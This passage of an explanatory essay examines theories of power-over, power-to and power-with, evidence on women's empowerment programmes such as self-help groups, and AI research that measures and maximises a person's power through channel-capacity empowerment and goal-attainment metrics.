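A second edition appeared in 2025. In Striewski's interview *Problematising Genealogy is to History what Psychoanalysis is to the Practical Self-Relation* (2026), Allen called the edition significantly revised and said she had long been interested in how a person can be oppressed by gender while dominating others through race or class. Her definitions suit this question well because they describe relations between particular actors rather than a total amount of power.

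According to its abstract, *The Power of Feminist Theory* (Allen 2025) adds material on intersectionality, transnational feminism and empowerment feminism. Allen also answers criticisms of Foucault, Arendt and Butler by Black feminists, philosophers of race, postcolonial theorists and Marxists, and adds the Black feminist writer bell hooks to these three as a main source. She now discusses Arendt before Butler, according to the publisher's contents list.

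One of the new topics is homonationalism, the use by governments and movements of their acceptance of gay people to present other nations or immigrants as backward. It creates a difficulty for Allen's 1999 definition of solidarity. In 2001 many supporters of the war in Afghanistan presented it as a fight for Afghan women. A Western women's group that campaigned for the war could have shared the goal of overthrowing a system of domination, since Taliban rule was one. By Allen's definition its members would have had solidarity, even if their campaign helped to put a foreign army in charge of the women they wanted to free. Wartenberg's test for transformative power had the same weakness.

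### Is power-over a kind of power-to?

Theorists who accepted that both power-over and power-to exist still disagreed about whether one includes the other. Allen and the later Lukes both thought that power-over is a special case of a more general ability. Lukes explained this with two Latin words from Spinoza, both of which English translates as "power". *Potentia* is the power of a person or thing to exist and act, while *potestas* is having another person in one's power. A landlord who can evict his tenant has *potestas* over her, and this is part of his *potentia* because evicting her is one of the things he can do.

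Pitkin thought that power-over and power-to were different concepts. She pointed out that someone may be able to do a thing entirely by herself, but having power over someone requires another person. Her observation is correct, but it doesn't show that power-over isn't an ability, since singing a duet also requires another person and is still something people can do.

Wartenberg had a stronger reason for separating power-over from power-to. He held that one person's power over another depends on third parties, whom he called peripheral agents. A landlord, for example, can threaten his tenant partly because other landlords will ask him for a reference before they rent to her. Allen and Lukes can accept this, because what a person is able to do nearly always depends on his circumstances. Wartenberg's argument shows that explaining the landlord's power over his tenant requires looking beyond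 the landlord, but it doesn't settle what power-over is.

Pansardi argued in 2012 that power-to is a relation between people, just as power-over is, because what someone can do depends on others. Theorists usually treat power-to as something that an individual has. But the tenant who knows plumbing can mend her boiler only if a shop will sell her the part. Abizadeh (2025) remarks in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* that even a strong man's power to lift boulders depends on other people not stopping him. Pansardi concluded that power-to and power-over describe the same social facts and pick out two aspects of a single concept of social power. She also wanted to give up Morriss's term "ableness", because she used "power" to mean what someone can do in their actual circumstances.

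In *A Response to Pamela Pansardi*, Morriss (2012) replied that Pansardi's stress on interdependence was an important point about the world but not about the concept of power. He held that power is still an ability, however many people it depends on. He thought power-over needed a narrower definition, and that theorists needed more words for the ways in which people affect one another. He accepted that "power" and "ability" differ in meaning, but not that this made his distinction between ability and ableness redundant.

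Morriss seems right about the concept. The tenant's need for a shop explains how she becomes able to mend her boiler, but it doesn't give her power over the shopkeeper, just as needing rain doesn't give a gardener power over the weather.

In 2021, Pansardi and Bindi found that most writers had stopped arguing about which term gives the real meaning of "power" and were using power-over, power-to and power-with as three freestanding concepts. They discuss a study of women in Hollywood films, in which Sutherland and Feltey observed that characters from minority groups were more likely to respond to domination with power-over than with power-to or power-with. Separate labels make this kind of comparison easy, but that doesn't show that there are three kinds of power. For example, a character who shoots her attacker is using an ability as well as overpowering him.

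If power-over is a kind of power-to, people who gain new abilities may also gain power over others. A labourer who learns to read and keep accounts, for example, may become a harsh foreman. People who think of the two kinds of power as quite separate may overlook this possibility.

### Power-to with a plural subject

Allen's definitions of power-to and power-with look very similar. Each is an ability to attain an end, and the main difference is that power-to belongs to an individual and power-with to a group. This raises the question of whether power-with is a distinct kind of power or just power-to held by a group.

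In one way, power-with is power-to held by a group. When we say that the tenants have the power to get the roof mended, we use "power to" in its ordinary sense, only with a plural subject. Lukes treats groups like this too. He says that they typically have trouble coordinating, but that a group that overcomes this can have power just as an individual can, and can choose whether to use it.

A group's power can differ from the sum of its members' powers. Suppose the landlord will mend the roof if at least 15 of his 20 tenants withhold their rent, and all 20 do. He will mend it whether or not a given tenant joins in, so on Dahl's measure each tenant's M is 1 − 1 = 0. If exactly 15 tenants withhold their rent, each of those 15 has an M of 1, because the strike would fail without her. The individual amounts add up to 0 with 20 strikers and 15 with 15 strikers, but in both cases the strikers taken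 together have an M of 1.

Philosophers who study joint action disagree about how much a description of each person leaves out. *Socially Extended Cognition and Shared Intentionality* quotes the conditions for saying that "we" intend something from Michael Bratman, who tries to explain joint action without a group mind. Under these conditions, two tenants intend to strike together if each intends that they both strike, because of the other's intention and through plans that fit together. All of these intentions belong to one tenant or the other.

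*What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* agrees that only individuals have intentions, but argues that a shared intention is more than a collection of separate ones. Each tenant's intention refers to the other's, so neither could have it if she were the only tenant in the building. This is hard to deny, and Bratman's conditions seem to imply it. One can describe a strike completely by describing the tenants, including what they expect of one another.

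Arash Abizadeh's *The Grammar of Social Power* (2023) offers a way to do without the plural subject. It defines an agent's social power as her capacity, in a given social setting, to bring about certain outcomes with the assistance of some people and despite the resistance of others. An organiser whom all her neighbours trust could then have the power to get the roof mended, with their assistance and despite the landlord's resistance. She would not have this power if her neighbours would ignore her. The account fits the organiser well, but it is less natural for a building where nobody leads and the tenants all decide together, because it gives each of the 20 tenants the same power to bring about one repair.

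Abizadeh allows for cases where nobody assists or nobody resists. Kolodny (2023), in *Partners and Patients*, objects that all power to act would then count as social power. A hermit who chops wood needs no help and meets no opposition, but his power isn't social. Kolodny drops resistance from the definition and suggests that social power is the capacity to bring something about with the assistance of partners and thereby to affect other people, whom he calls patients.

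So power-with is power-to held by a group, but people have to create the group first. The tenant who knows plumbing existed before she was able to fix her boiler, whereas the strikers were only neighbours until they agreed to strike. If they stop trusting one another, they will be only neighbours again, even though each still has the same skills.

### Strikers and price-fixers

McAlevey counts rent strikes among the victories of organising, which she distinguishes from mobilising. Mobilisers rally people who already agree with them, whereas organisers try to win over nearly everybody in a limited setting, such as a workplace or a block of flats, including people who dislike politics. Zheng, who draws on McAlevey, calls the result "solidarity from below", meaning the ability of otherwise powerless people to organise for social change.

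Everyone in the debate can agree that the striking tenants have power-with, and they plainly have power over the landlord as well. Abizadeh thinks each kind of power can be the basis of the other. The tenants' agreement gives them power over the landlord, while a union may be able to act as one only because it has the power to discipline its members.

A cartel works almost the same way as a rent strike. In the early 1990s the American firm Archer Daniels Midland and four Asian firms fixed the world price of lysine, an amino acid that farmers add to animal feed. People at Archer Daniels Midland had a saying that their competitors were their friends and their customers were their enemies. Executives from the firms met in hotels, agreed on prices and market shares, and checked one another's sales figures. The FBI recorded some of the meetings.

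The firms had power-with in Allen's sense because they had agreed on an end that they could reach only together. They weren't fond of each other, and each had good reason to suspect the others of cheating, but her definition doesn't require affection. Five firms were enough because farmers needed what they sold, so their power didn't rely on numbers, as Arendt's account would suggest it did. Zheng likewise says that workers have leverage because their labour is necessary, as well as because there are so many of them.

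The farmers bought their feed without knowing about the agreement, so they couldn't resist it. Kolodny's account handles their case better than Abizadeh's, since they are patients whether or not they resist.

American courts once had trouble telling strikers from price-fixers. In 1908 the Supreme Court ruled that a hatters' union had broken the law against restraints of trade by organising a boycott of a manufacturer. Congress responded in 1914 with a law declaring that human labour is not a commodity. Judges who looked only at how people combined had some reason to treat strikes and price-fixing alike, because in both a group refuses to deal except on agreed terms. The two differ in the position of the people on each side. The tenants want a dry flat that the landlord already owes them, while the lysine firms wanted to charge more to customers who had nowhere else to buy.

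### A mob and a boycott

In March 1892 a white mob took three Black men, Thomas Moss, Calvin McDowell and Will Stewart, from the jail in Memphis, Tennessee, and shot them. The three ran a grocery that was taking customers from a white competitor. The killers had planned the raid together, and one man could hardly have carried it out alone.

The lynchers had power-with by Allen's definition, and they used it to dominate and kill prisoners. Arendt would have called the shooting violence, but she also described the extreme form of power as "All against One", which a lynching closely resembles. Follett might have tried to exclude the mob from power-with, because in *The New State* (1918) she distinguished a group, whose members work out a view together, from a crowd, whose members imitate each other. But these men had met beforehand to decide which prisoners to take, so they fit her description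 of a crowd less well than rioters do.

Allen's view therefore seems right. People can have power-with even when their purpose is terrible, as Arendt's slave masters did, and "with" describes how the members of a group relate to one another, not how they relate to people outside it.

Zheng tries to tie this kind of power more closely to justice. She holds that people can legitimately join together freely to improve their conditions in pursuit of what they sincerely think is just, even if they are badly wrong. On her account, the crowd that stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 might have had solidarity from below and abused it. She adds that groups that exclude people will eventually reach a limit, because the people they shut out outnumber them and could build a larger group.

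This is too hopeful as a prediction. In 1890 Black people were already a majority in Mississippi and South Carolina, and white mobs went on lynching them for decades. A majority has power-with only if its members can meet and organise, and the mobs, helped by sheriffs and juries, were trying to prevent that.

Sometimes people's acts combine without any agreement. In a bank run, each depositor hears a rumour and withdraws her savings, and the bank fails. The depositors caused this, but it would be strange to say that they had the power to close the bank, since they didn't want it to fail. According to Abizadeh (2025), an agent has wielded power only if she favours the outcome, so a man who shows his wallet to a thief hasn't exercised power to bring about his own mugging.

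The test doesn't help when people do favour the outcome. In January 2019, after 35 days of a US government shutdown, ten air traffic controllers called in sick, and Zheng reports that the shutdown ended within hours. If the controllers had agreed to do this, they had power-with. If each was simply exhausted after a second missed pay cheque, Allen would have to say they lacked it, although the effect on the government was the same. Lukes would agree with her, since he attributes power only to things that can act as agents. On Abizadeh's wider account, people can exercise power-with through joint action, strategic coordination, and even non-strategic coordination.

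Events in Memphis after the lynching suggest why Allen's narrower definition is worth keeping. Many Black residents left the city, and many of those who stayed stopped riding the streetcars. The journalist Ida B. Wells, a friend of Moss, recalled in her autobiography that about six weeks later two men from the streetcar company came to her newspaper to ask for help winning the passengers back. They had assumed that Black people were afraid of the new electric cars. The passengers' separate decisions were already losing the company money, but nobody could have used those decisions to bargain or promised to reverse them. Wells then went to two of the largest Black churches in the city, told the congregations about the visit and urged them to stay off the cars. A congregation that took her advice could also decide together how long to stay off and what the company would have to do to get its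 passengers back.

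## What happened when empowerment became a policy goal

The congregations in Memphis organised without being paid to, but a century later governments, charities and aid agencies were paying to set up groups in which poor women would become more powerful. They called this empowerment, a word that social theorists use for the process of gaining power-to or power-with. The writers who brought the idea into development work disagreed about what a programme should increase.

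### From organisers to agencies

In the early 1990s, the Indian activist Srilatha Batliwala, who helped to start a women's education programme in Karnataka, wrote one of the most influential accounts of empowerment. She wanted women to gain control over resources, such as land, money and knowledge, and over beliefs about who deserves them. She thought outsiders could bring new ideas, but the process had to grow into a mass movement that changed relations between women and men.

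Jo Rowlands, a British researcher who studied women's groups in Honduras, put more weight on how women saw themselves. A woman may have the right to speak at a meeting and still believe her opinion isn't worth hearing. Rowlands therefore wanted women to see themselves as able and entitled to make decisions. She looked for changes in women themselves, in their close relationships and in what they did with others. In *Three faces of agency in feminist economics*, the economist Naila Kabeer (2020) credits Rowlands's work and her own from the 1990s for the distinction between power-within, power-to and power-with.

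Lisa VeneKlasen and Valerie Miller used the same three terms in a 2002 handbook for campaigners. They described power within as the confidence and dignity that people gain when they understand their situation and see that they could change it. They also took up Lukes's point that power can shape what people want, and called this invisible power. Lobbying may be enough to change a decision, but they thought countering invisible power required efforts to change how people see themselves.

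Development agencies adopted the language of empowerment more readily than its politics. In 2004 the World Bank and the British aid ministry held a meeting on power and rights because their staff increasingly used these words, but the ideas were less evident in the agencies' work against poverty. By then the United Nations had made women's empowerment one of its eight Millennium Development Goals. In *Gender equality and women's empowerment*, Kabeer (2005) called the goal's target "disappointingly narrow" because it covered only the gap between girls and boys in education.

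### Resources, agency and achievements

Kabeer (1999), in *Resources, Agency, Achievements*, gave what became the standard definition of empowerment, the process by which people who have been denied the ability to make strategic life choices gain that ability. Strategic choices, such as whom to marry, where to live and how many children to have, shape much of the rest of a person's life. A man who has always had such choices may be very powerful, but he isn't empowered in Kabeer's sense, because he was never denied them.

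To measure the process, she divided it into resources, agency and achievements. Suppose a programme lends a married woman the money to buy two goats. The goats are a resource, but they help her less if her husband can sell them without asking, so a researcher also needs to know the terms on which she holds them. Agency is the process of making choices and acting on them, which can include bargaining and deception. The researcher would ask who decided to take the loan, who sells the milk and who keeps the money. Achievements are the results, such as whether her daughter now stays at school.

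Kabeer (2001) insisted, in a later version of the paper, that no indicator means much until a researcher has checked it against the other dimensions. In her example from India, fewer children die where more women can read, but this may only mean that mothers are doing better at a job that everyone already expected of them, which Kabeer calls "effective" agency. If deaths before the age of five fell after a literacy campaign from 60 to 40 per 1,000 boys and from 90 to 60 per 1,000 girls, girls would still be one and a half times as likely as boys to die. If both rates had fallen to 40, mothers might have been acting against the belief that daughters are worth less than sons, which would be "transformative" agency. But a new clinic that treated every child free could also have closed the gap, so the researcher would still need to find out what the mothers did.

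Agencies wanted a number they could compare across countries. The International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) used Kabeer's definition for its index of women's empowerment in farming. IFPRI's *WEAI Glossary* (2025) classifies a woman as empowered if she is adequate on at least eight of ten indicators. Her classification doesn't change if she rises from three to seven or falls from ten to eight. A simple count of empowered women can therefore miss the process of change that Kabeer was defining.

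Her categories also overlap. Glennerster's slides on measurement, *Alternative frameworks*, list human capital as a resource and education as an achievement, though a girl's schooling is both.

### What self-help groups changed

Much of the best evidence concerns self-help groups. In the usual model, women meet regularly, pay savings into a common fund and lend to one another, and later the group may borrow from a bank. Some groups also get training in business, health or women's rights. Brody, De Hoop and colleagues (2015), in *Economic Self-Help Group Programs for Improving Women's Empowerment*, reviewed 23 quantitative studies and 11 qualitative ones. They averaged the results of randomised trials and the more careful non-randomised studies, in standard deviations:

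| Outcome | Average effect | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economic, mostly a say over household spending | 0.18 | 0.05 to 0.31 | 7 |
| Freedom of movement | 0.18 | 0.06 to 0.31 | 3 |
| Say over family size | 0.26 | −0.04 to 0.56 | 4 |
| Political, such as voting and going to meetings | 0.19 | 0.01 to 0.36 | 2 |
| Psychological, such as self-confidence | 0.02 | −0.21 to 0.26 | 2 |

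These effects are small. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.18 means the average member would score higher than about 57 in 100 women outside the groups, instead of 50. This estimate depends on leaving out the weaker studies. Women who join a group may have been bolder to begin with, and the studies that did least to allow for this found an average economic effect of 0.65, about three times the figure from randomised trials.

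The psychological result is less informative than it looks because nearly all the weight comes from one Indian study, which asked women how far they agreed that they had control over their own lives. Women in the qualitative studies did say they felt more confident. One question is a crude way to measure power within, but women who are pleased with a group may also exaggerate what it did for them. Ghosal (2025) has registered a trial, *Assessing the impact of a psychological empowerment programme to Women's Self-help Groups*, that adds sessions on agency and aspirations to a government's existing training.

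Brody and colleagues also found no evidence that the groups increase domestic violence. However, the two studies behind that average asked women whether they condoned violence, and women who condemn it may still suffer it. In one of the Indian studies, members in conservative areas became much less happy. Its researchers thought that neighbours were punishing women who acted independently, and that the women felt torn.

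### Income, training or the group

Averages like these can't show whether women gained from acting together, from having money or from what trainers taught them. Groups with training had an economic effect of 0.26, compared with 0.06 for groups without it, but only two studies covered groups without training.

A trial in Mongolia tested the effect of groups more directly by offering women group loans in some villages and individual loans in others. Members of a group were jointly liable for its loan. Díaz-Martin, Gopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Greater than the Sum of the Parts*, report that group loans raised the share of women with a business by nine percentage points, from 39 per cent, while individual loans had no effect. The researchers thought that group members held one another to account. If so, the groups worked partly through members' power over each other, since each woman had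 to answer to her neighbours for the shared debt.

Díaz-Martin and colleagues found that financial groups increased women's say in household decisions in only five of the 15 studies they examined. This suggests that access to money does not automatically give a woman more say at home, although several of the programmes did little for household finances. The groups reduced violence by husbands and partners only when they included sessions aimed at reducing it. A South African programme that added sessions on HIV and gender to small loans cut such violence by more than half. In India, a longer course on gender reduced physical violence by 27 per cent, but the share of women who reported emotional violence rose from 76 to 90 per cent.

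Newer trials also suggest that a programme's effects depend on what it adds to the money. The National Academies' *Women's Empowerment, Population Dynamics, and Socioeconomic Development* (2025) describes a trial in Burkina Faso that compared two packages with no programme. Both packages included a savings group, business training, cash and monthly coaching, and one added family discussions about gender and child protection. Women in both gained more say over their children's health and well-being, and the gains were larger where families had the discussions. In Nepal, a 2023 trial gave some girls training and support, and others the same help plus a campaign to change their communities' views. Eight months later, girls in the campaign areas knew more about sexual and reproductive health and took part in more collective activities.

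A 2024 synthesis of 11 farming programmes in nine countries, also described by the National Academies, is the clearest sign that power-with and power at home can change separately. The results were mostly null, but women's belief in what they could do as a group was more likely to improve than their power within the household.

This evidence suggests that money alone seldom empowers women. Díaz-Martin and colleagues conclude that groups help mainly because they let a programme reach many women at once with loans, information and training. But groups can also create relationships that outlast the programme. More than a year later, Indian borrowers whose groups had met weekly were seeing each other 7.5 times a month, compared with 5.5 for those whose groups had met monthly. Such ties seem to have drawn women into politics in India, though apparently not elsewhere.

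Researchers may be missing some of these effects because they usually interview women one at a time. CGIAR (2025), a network of agricultural research centres, describes a "critical gap" in measuring group-based approaches and has compared individual and group interviews about collective agency.

### Choosing between bad options

Most of these studies treat it as a gain when a woman makes more decisions. Kabeer thought a choice shows power only if the person had real alternatives and could see them. A woman who takes a job because her children are hungry may be making what Kabeer calls a "distress sale" of her labour, while another woman may take the same job to become more independent.

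Women's own preferences also make empowerment hard to measure. When a programme in rural Bangladesh gave livestock to very poor women, they kept ownership of the animals but moved about less freely than before. The women preferred not to work outside the home, and the animals helped them avoid it, but a researcher who measured mobility would conclude that they had lost power. The women may have been glad to escape hard work for other people, or they may have learned to want what their neighbours thought proper.

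In 2013 the political theorist Mary Caputi criticised power feminists such as Naomi Wolf for ignoring this problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she objected that they define empowerment as individual choice and pay little attention to the options women have. She also thought they copied a masculine idea of power and were "enthralled by the display of 'power over'". She is right about options. Her objection to masculine power is weaker, because a girl who refuses the husband her father has picked is also asserting herself, and it would be odd to criticise her for that.

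The philosopher Serene Khader dealt with the problem more fully in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). People form adaptive preferences to fit their circumstances, like a tenant who has come to think that damp is normal. Khader was concerned with what she called inappropriately adaptive preferences, which meet three conditions:

1. The preference is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing.
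2. She formed it under conditions that were bad for her flourishing.
3. We believe that she might be persuaded to change it if she examined it and her conditions improved.

The definition assumes that some things are good for people whether or not they currently want them, a view philosophers call perfectionism. Khader's version is deliberative, meaning that people should work out together what those things are. She also denied that oppression usually destroys a woman's whole sense of her worth. A woman may think she has no right to eat before her husband and still bargain hard over the price of grain. Khader therefore defined empowerment as overcoming one or more of these preferences in a way that strengthens some part of a person's sense of what she is entitled to and makes her better able to pursue her flourishing.

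Khader's hardest case concerns young women in Tanzania who chose clitoridectomy, the removal of the clitoris, after a programme meant to empower them had taught them about the practice. The programme succeeded if empowerment is simply choice, but failed if it means rejecting harmful customs. Khader says the women were empowered in that they used their ability to weigh the options and decide, but disempowered in that few of those options would have let them flourish without a serious loss. For example, where an uncut woman can't marry and an unmarried woman can't support herself, the operation may protect a woman's livelihood while harming her body. Khader calls it "tragic" when people can't pursue their basic flourishing in several parts of life at once.

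This description seems right. If the women already understand the harm, another lesson about it will probably help them less than a way to earn a living without marrying.

Under Khader's definition, "we" still judge whose preferences are suspect, and in development work "we" often means someone who controls a budget. Deliberation is a good safeguard only if the parties can disagree safely. A woman who hopes for a loan has a reason to tell the trainer what the trainer wants to hear, and Brody and colleagues warn that members may do the same with researchers.

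### Empowering people as a way of governing them

A programme that teaches poor women to be confident and enterprising can imply that they are poor because they lacked confidence and enterprise. By 2007 Batliwala complained that this had happened in India, where officials had replaced organising with small loans and a struggle over social power had become a matter of individual advancement. Kabeer reports a similar complaint from mothers in a Mexican cash programme that required them to attend training sessions. They asked for training that would help them earn a living, and for sessions that would teach men how to treat their families.

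Self-help is also hardest for the poorest women. Women told researchers that the poorest seldom joined the groups, and Brody and colleagues suggest that some can't afford the savings or don't feel welcome. Poor women don't have to save or attend meetings to benefit from a change in the law. Between 1976 and 2005, several Indian states gave Hindu daughters the same inheritance rights as sons, and the National Academies cite research that links these reforms to women having more say at home and more freedom to travel alone. The reforms didn't depend on teaching women self-esteem first, though women still had to be able to claim their inheritance.

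The American political theorist Barbara Cruikshank criticised empowerment more generally in *The Will to Empower* (1999), drawing on Foucault to argue that empowering people is itself a way of governing them. One of her examples was the American War on Poverty of the 1960s, which called for the "maximum feasible participation" of poor people in local programmes. To achieve this, reformers had to decide who counted as poor, what was holding them back and how they should learn to act for themselves. They did not have to force the participants, because the programme worked by shaping what people wanted and did. Cruikshank found the same pattern in California's self-esteem movement, which treated problems such as dependence on welfare as partly a matter of how people felt about themselves.

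Some practitioners accept part of this. The development scholar Robert Chambers speaks of a "power to empower", and says that people who have power can't disown it and should use it to empower others. This is close to what Wartenberg called transformative power. Cruikshank's argument applies even to well-intentioned programmes, because whoever runs one chooses whom to help, which abilities count and when the help has worked.

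Such programmes aren't necessarily bad, and Cruikshank didn't think all government was bad. It is better to judge a programme by whether its participants can use it for their own purposes. Some local groups funded by the War on Poverty used the money to organise protests against city governments. Mayors complained, and in 1967 Congress allowed local officials to take over the programmes. Although the participants had gained real power-with, they couldn't ensure that they kept the funding.

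The Self-Employed Women's Association in India was in a stronger position. The women's wing of a textile union set it up in the early 1970s for street vendors, home workers and others whom the union had failed to represent. Officials at first refused to register it as a union because its members had no employer to bargain with. The women replied that they had to bargain with the police, local officials and middlemen, and they won registration. According to Kabeer, one of their first campaigns was for state identity cards that recognised them as workers. Such cards also make women easier for the state to count and supervise, as Cruikshank might have pointed out, but these women had organised to demand them.

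## How AI researchers measure and maximize a person's power

People who ran women's empowerment programmes had to decide which of the women's abilities counted. Some AI researchers hope to avoid most of that decision by defining a person's power mathematically and designing assistants that increase it without first working out what that person wants.

### Why not infer the goal?

Researchers usually design an AI assistant to infer a person's goal from her actions and then help her reach it. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) point out in *AvE* that this inference can fail when the assistant has the wrong model of the person. If a tenant carries boxes into the hall to make room for a plumber, an assistant might wrongly conclude that she is moving out and cancel her electricity. Holding the door open would help her whether or not she was moving out.

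*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with programming assistants. The assistant suggests a large block of code, the programmer accepts it, and she then spends time fixing the part it guessed wrong. It could ask her what she wants, but frequent questions interrupt her work. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) adds that people's goals change, and that their behaviour may not reveal what those goals are.

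These are good reasons not to rely on a single guess about a person's goal, but they don't show that assistants should stop guessing. In experiments by Du and colleagues, inferring the person's goal worked better than increasing their power when the assistant had a short, correct list of possible goals, but worse when the list was long or wrong.

### Power as channel capacity

Most of this work starts from a measure that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed for animals and robots in *Empowerment*. They wanted one quantity that any agent could usefully increase, so that a designer would not have to write separate goals for each agent. They thought that sugar helps a bacterium, status helps a chimpanzee and money helps a person because each gives the agent more options.

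Counting an agent's possible actions wouldn't capture this, because two actions can have the same result and one action can have several. Klyubin and colleagues therefore borrowed from the theory of communication. They treated an agent's actions as a message that it sends into the world, and what it senses later as the message that comes back. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a number of time steps, n, and list every sequence of n actions the agent could take.
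2. For each sequence a, find the probability p(s|a) that the agent will sense s after the last action. These probabilities make up the "channel".
3. Suppose the agent picks sequences at random, with probabilities p(a). The mutual information between actions and results is the average number of bits that the result reveals about which sequence the agent picked: I(A; S) = Σ p(a) p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a) / p(s)], where the sum runs over all sequences and results.
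4. Find the p(a) that makes I(A; S) as large as possible. This maximum is the capacity of the channel, and Klyubin and colleagues call it the agent's empowerment.

If a tenant's heating dial has four settings and each produces a different temperature, her channel-capacity empowerment over the heating is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If two of the settings produce the same temperature, it is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If the landlord has switched the boiler off, her empowerment is zero because the dial no longer affects the temperature.

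Unlike empowerment in Kabeer's sense, channel capacity is a level rather than a process, and a millionaire or a bacterium can have plenty of it. It also depends on what an agent could do, not on what it does, so a tenant who never moves the dial still has her 2 bits. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in an introduction also called *Empowerment*, stress that an agent seeking empowerment does not actually make the random choices in step 4.

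### Assistants that increase it

Klyubin and colleagues were thinking of agents that increase their own empowerment. In 2017 Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani suggested that robots should also keep people's empowerment high. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes this as one of three rules of thumb that Salge and Polani offered in place of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics.

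Channel capacity is hard to compute except in simple settings, so the researchers who built such assistants used substitutes. Du and colleagues measured the variety of final states a person could reach. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, instead trained a neural network to estimate how much a person's actions influence what happens later. They compared the two methods on a grid where the assistant can push blocks out of a person's way. On the moderately and highly complex versions, their assistant did significantly better than Du and colleagues' assistant, which did worse than one that moved at random.

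Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to language models that complete code. They reasoned that a programmer typing something predictable has little influence over how the program turns out, so the assistant should type it for her and stop when a real decision comes up. To train the assistant, they cut existing programs at random points. A language model estimated the probability of the text that followed, and the assistant learned to write the longest stretch whose probability stayed above a threshold. In their user study, the threshold was one in 16.

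Eighteen people tried this assistant and an untrained version of the same model without knowing which was which. The untrained version could suggest at most 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time.

| | Trained to empower | Untrained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

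Most participants (78 per cent) said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more (p = 0.015). A smaller majority (61 per cent) found its suggestions more relevant, but this result was not statistically significant (p = 0.24).

People evidently liked an assistant that interrupted them less, but it is less clear that it gave them more power. By these figures, the average participant accepted about 17 suggestions from the trained assistant and 21 from the other. The reported results cover what people liked and kept, not whether they solved more problems. The evidence about solving problems comes from simulations in which a second language model played the programmer. In these simulations, training the assistant to empower the programmer raised the programmer's success rate by an average of 192 per cent over a more ordinary kind of training. The method also uses predictability instead of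 calculating channel capacity. Under some assumptions, predictability sets an upper limit on how much influence the next piece of typing can have.

### Seven useless switches

Klyubin and colleagues noticed that their measure counts abilities whether or not they are useful. For example, an animal that lives in complete darkness but can produce a flash gains empowerment from keeping its eyes, because it can see the flash, even if flashing is of no use to it. This is harmless in a theory of evolution, but it is awkward for an assistant meant to maximize a person's empowerment, because the assistant could raise the measure by giving the person abilities they have no use for.

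Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved that the worry is justified. In their example, an assistant chooses between two control panels for a person who has three moves and might have any of four goals. One panel has seven switches that affect nothing she could want. At each move she can flip a switch or do nothing, so she has eight choices per move and 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. The other panel lets her reach any of the four goals. She can go to one of them at any of the three moves, or stay where she is, so there are only 13 possible histories, or about 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximises channel capacity would give her the useless switches, and she couldn't reach any of the four goals.

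The example was designed to make capacity fail, but it fails for a general reason. People care whether a room is clean, not where each speck of dust is, so there are always far more things to influence than things anyone cares about.

Capacity also doesn't measure whether a person can find the right action. Suppose somebody rewires a lift so that each of its four buttons goes to the wrong floor. The buttons still lead to four different floors, so the capacity is still 2 bits. But a visitor who presses "3" has lost power in the sense that matters to her, because she will end up on another floor.

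### Counting attainable goals

Jobst Heitzig, who also co-wrote the switch example, and Ram Potham have designed a measure that avoids both problems. They introduced it in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and derived it more fully in August 2026.

They start with how well a person could attain one particular goal. A goal is any set of states of the world, such as all those in which the roof no longer leaks. Her goal-attainment capability, C, is:

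- 1 if the goal already holds
- 0 if it doesn't hold and nothing more can happen
- otherwise γ times the average value of C in the states that could come next, where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes slow success count for less.

If delay doesn't matter, C is the probability that she would attain the goal if she tried. This probability is calculated from a model of how she behaves, including her habits, her mistakes and what she expects of other people. C is therefore low for the rewired lift. The assistant doesn't check whether she actually has the goal. Heitzig and Potham require, among other things, that C depend only on how likely different courses of events are, and that it be zero exactly when the goal is out of reach. They admit that other formulas also satisfy their axioms and that they chose the simplest.

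A person's individual power, I, combines her capabilities for all possible goals:

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

The sum runs over the goals, and ζ (zeta) sets how much the measure favours reliable success. They derived the formula from seven axioms.

| Axiom | What it demands |
| --- | --- |
| Neutrality | Only the capabilities matter, not which goals they belong to |
| Monotonicity | Becoming better able to attain any goal increases power |
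| Independence | A goal that is equally attainable in two situations can't affect which of them gives more power |
| Unreachable goals | Adding a goal that she has no chance of attaining changes nothing |
| Reliability preference | Shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power |
| Delay invariance | Delaying all goals equally doesn't change which situation gives more power |
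| Additivity | Powers in two unrelated situations add up |

Suppose a tenant can choose any of four flats and be certain of getting it. Ignoring delay, C is 1 for each flat, so I = log₂ (1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2 bits. Now suppose she can only enter one of two draws, each of which gives her one of two flats with equal probability. She can still aim for any of the four, but C is now ½ for each. At ζ = 2, each flat contributes ¼, so the sum is 1 and I = log₂ 1 = 0 bits. By this measure, choosing between the draws gives her no more power than being assigned a flat.

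The result depends heavily on ζ. At ζ = 1 the draws would be worth 1 bit, and at ζ = 3 they would be worth −1 bit, less than having a flat assigned. The reliability axiom requires only that ζ be greater than 1. Heitzig and Potham favour 2 partly for its symmetry. A person who can choose freely among k outcomes has log₂ k bits, and at ζ = 2 a person whose outcome is left entirely to chance has −log₂ k. The symmetry is elegant, but it is a weak reason to treat people's risks one way rather than another. It also requires power to be negative, which is impossible under their own rule that every state must satisfy at least one possible goal.

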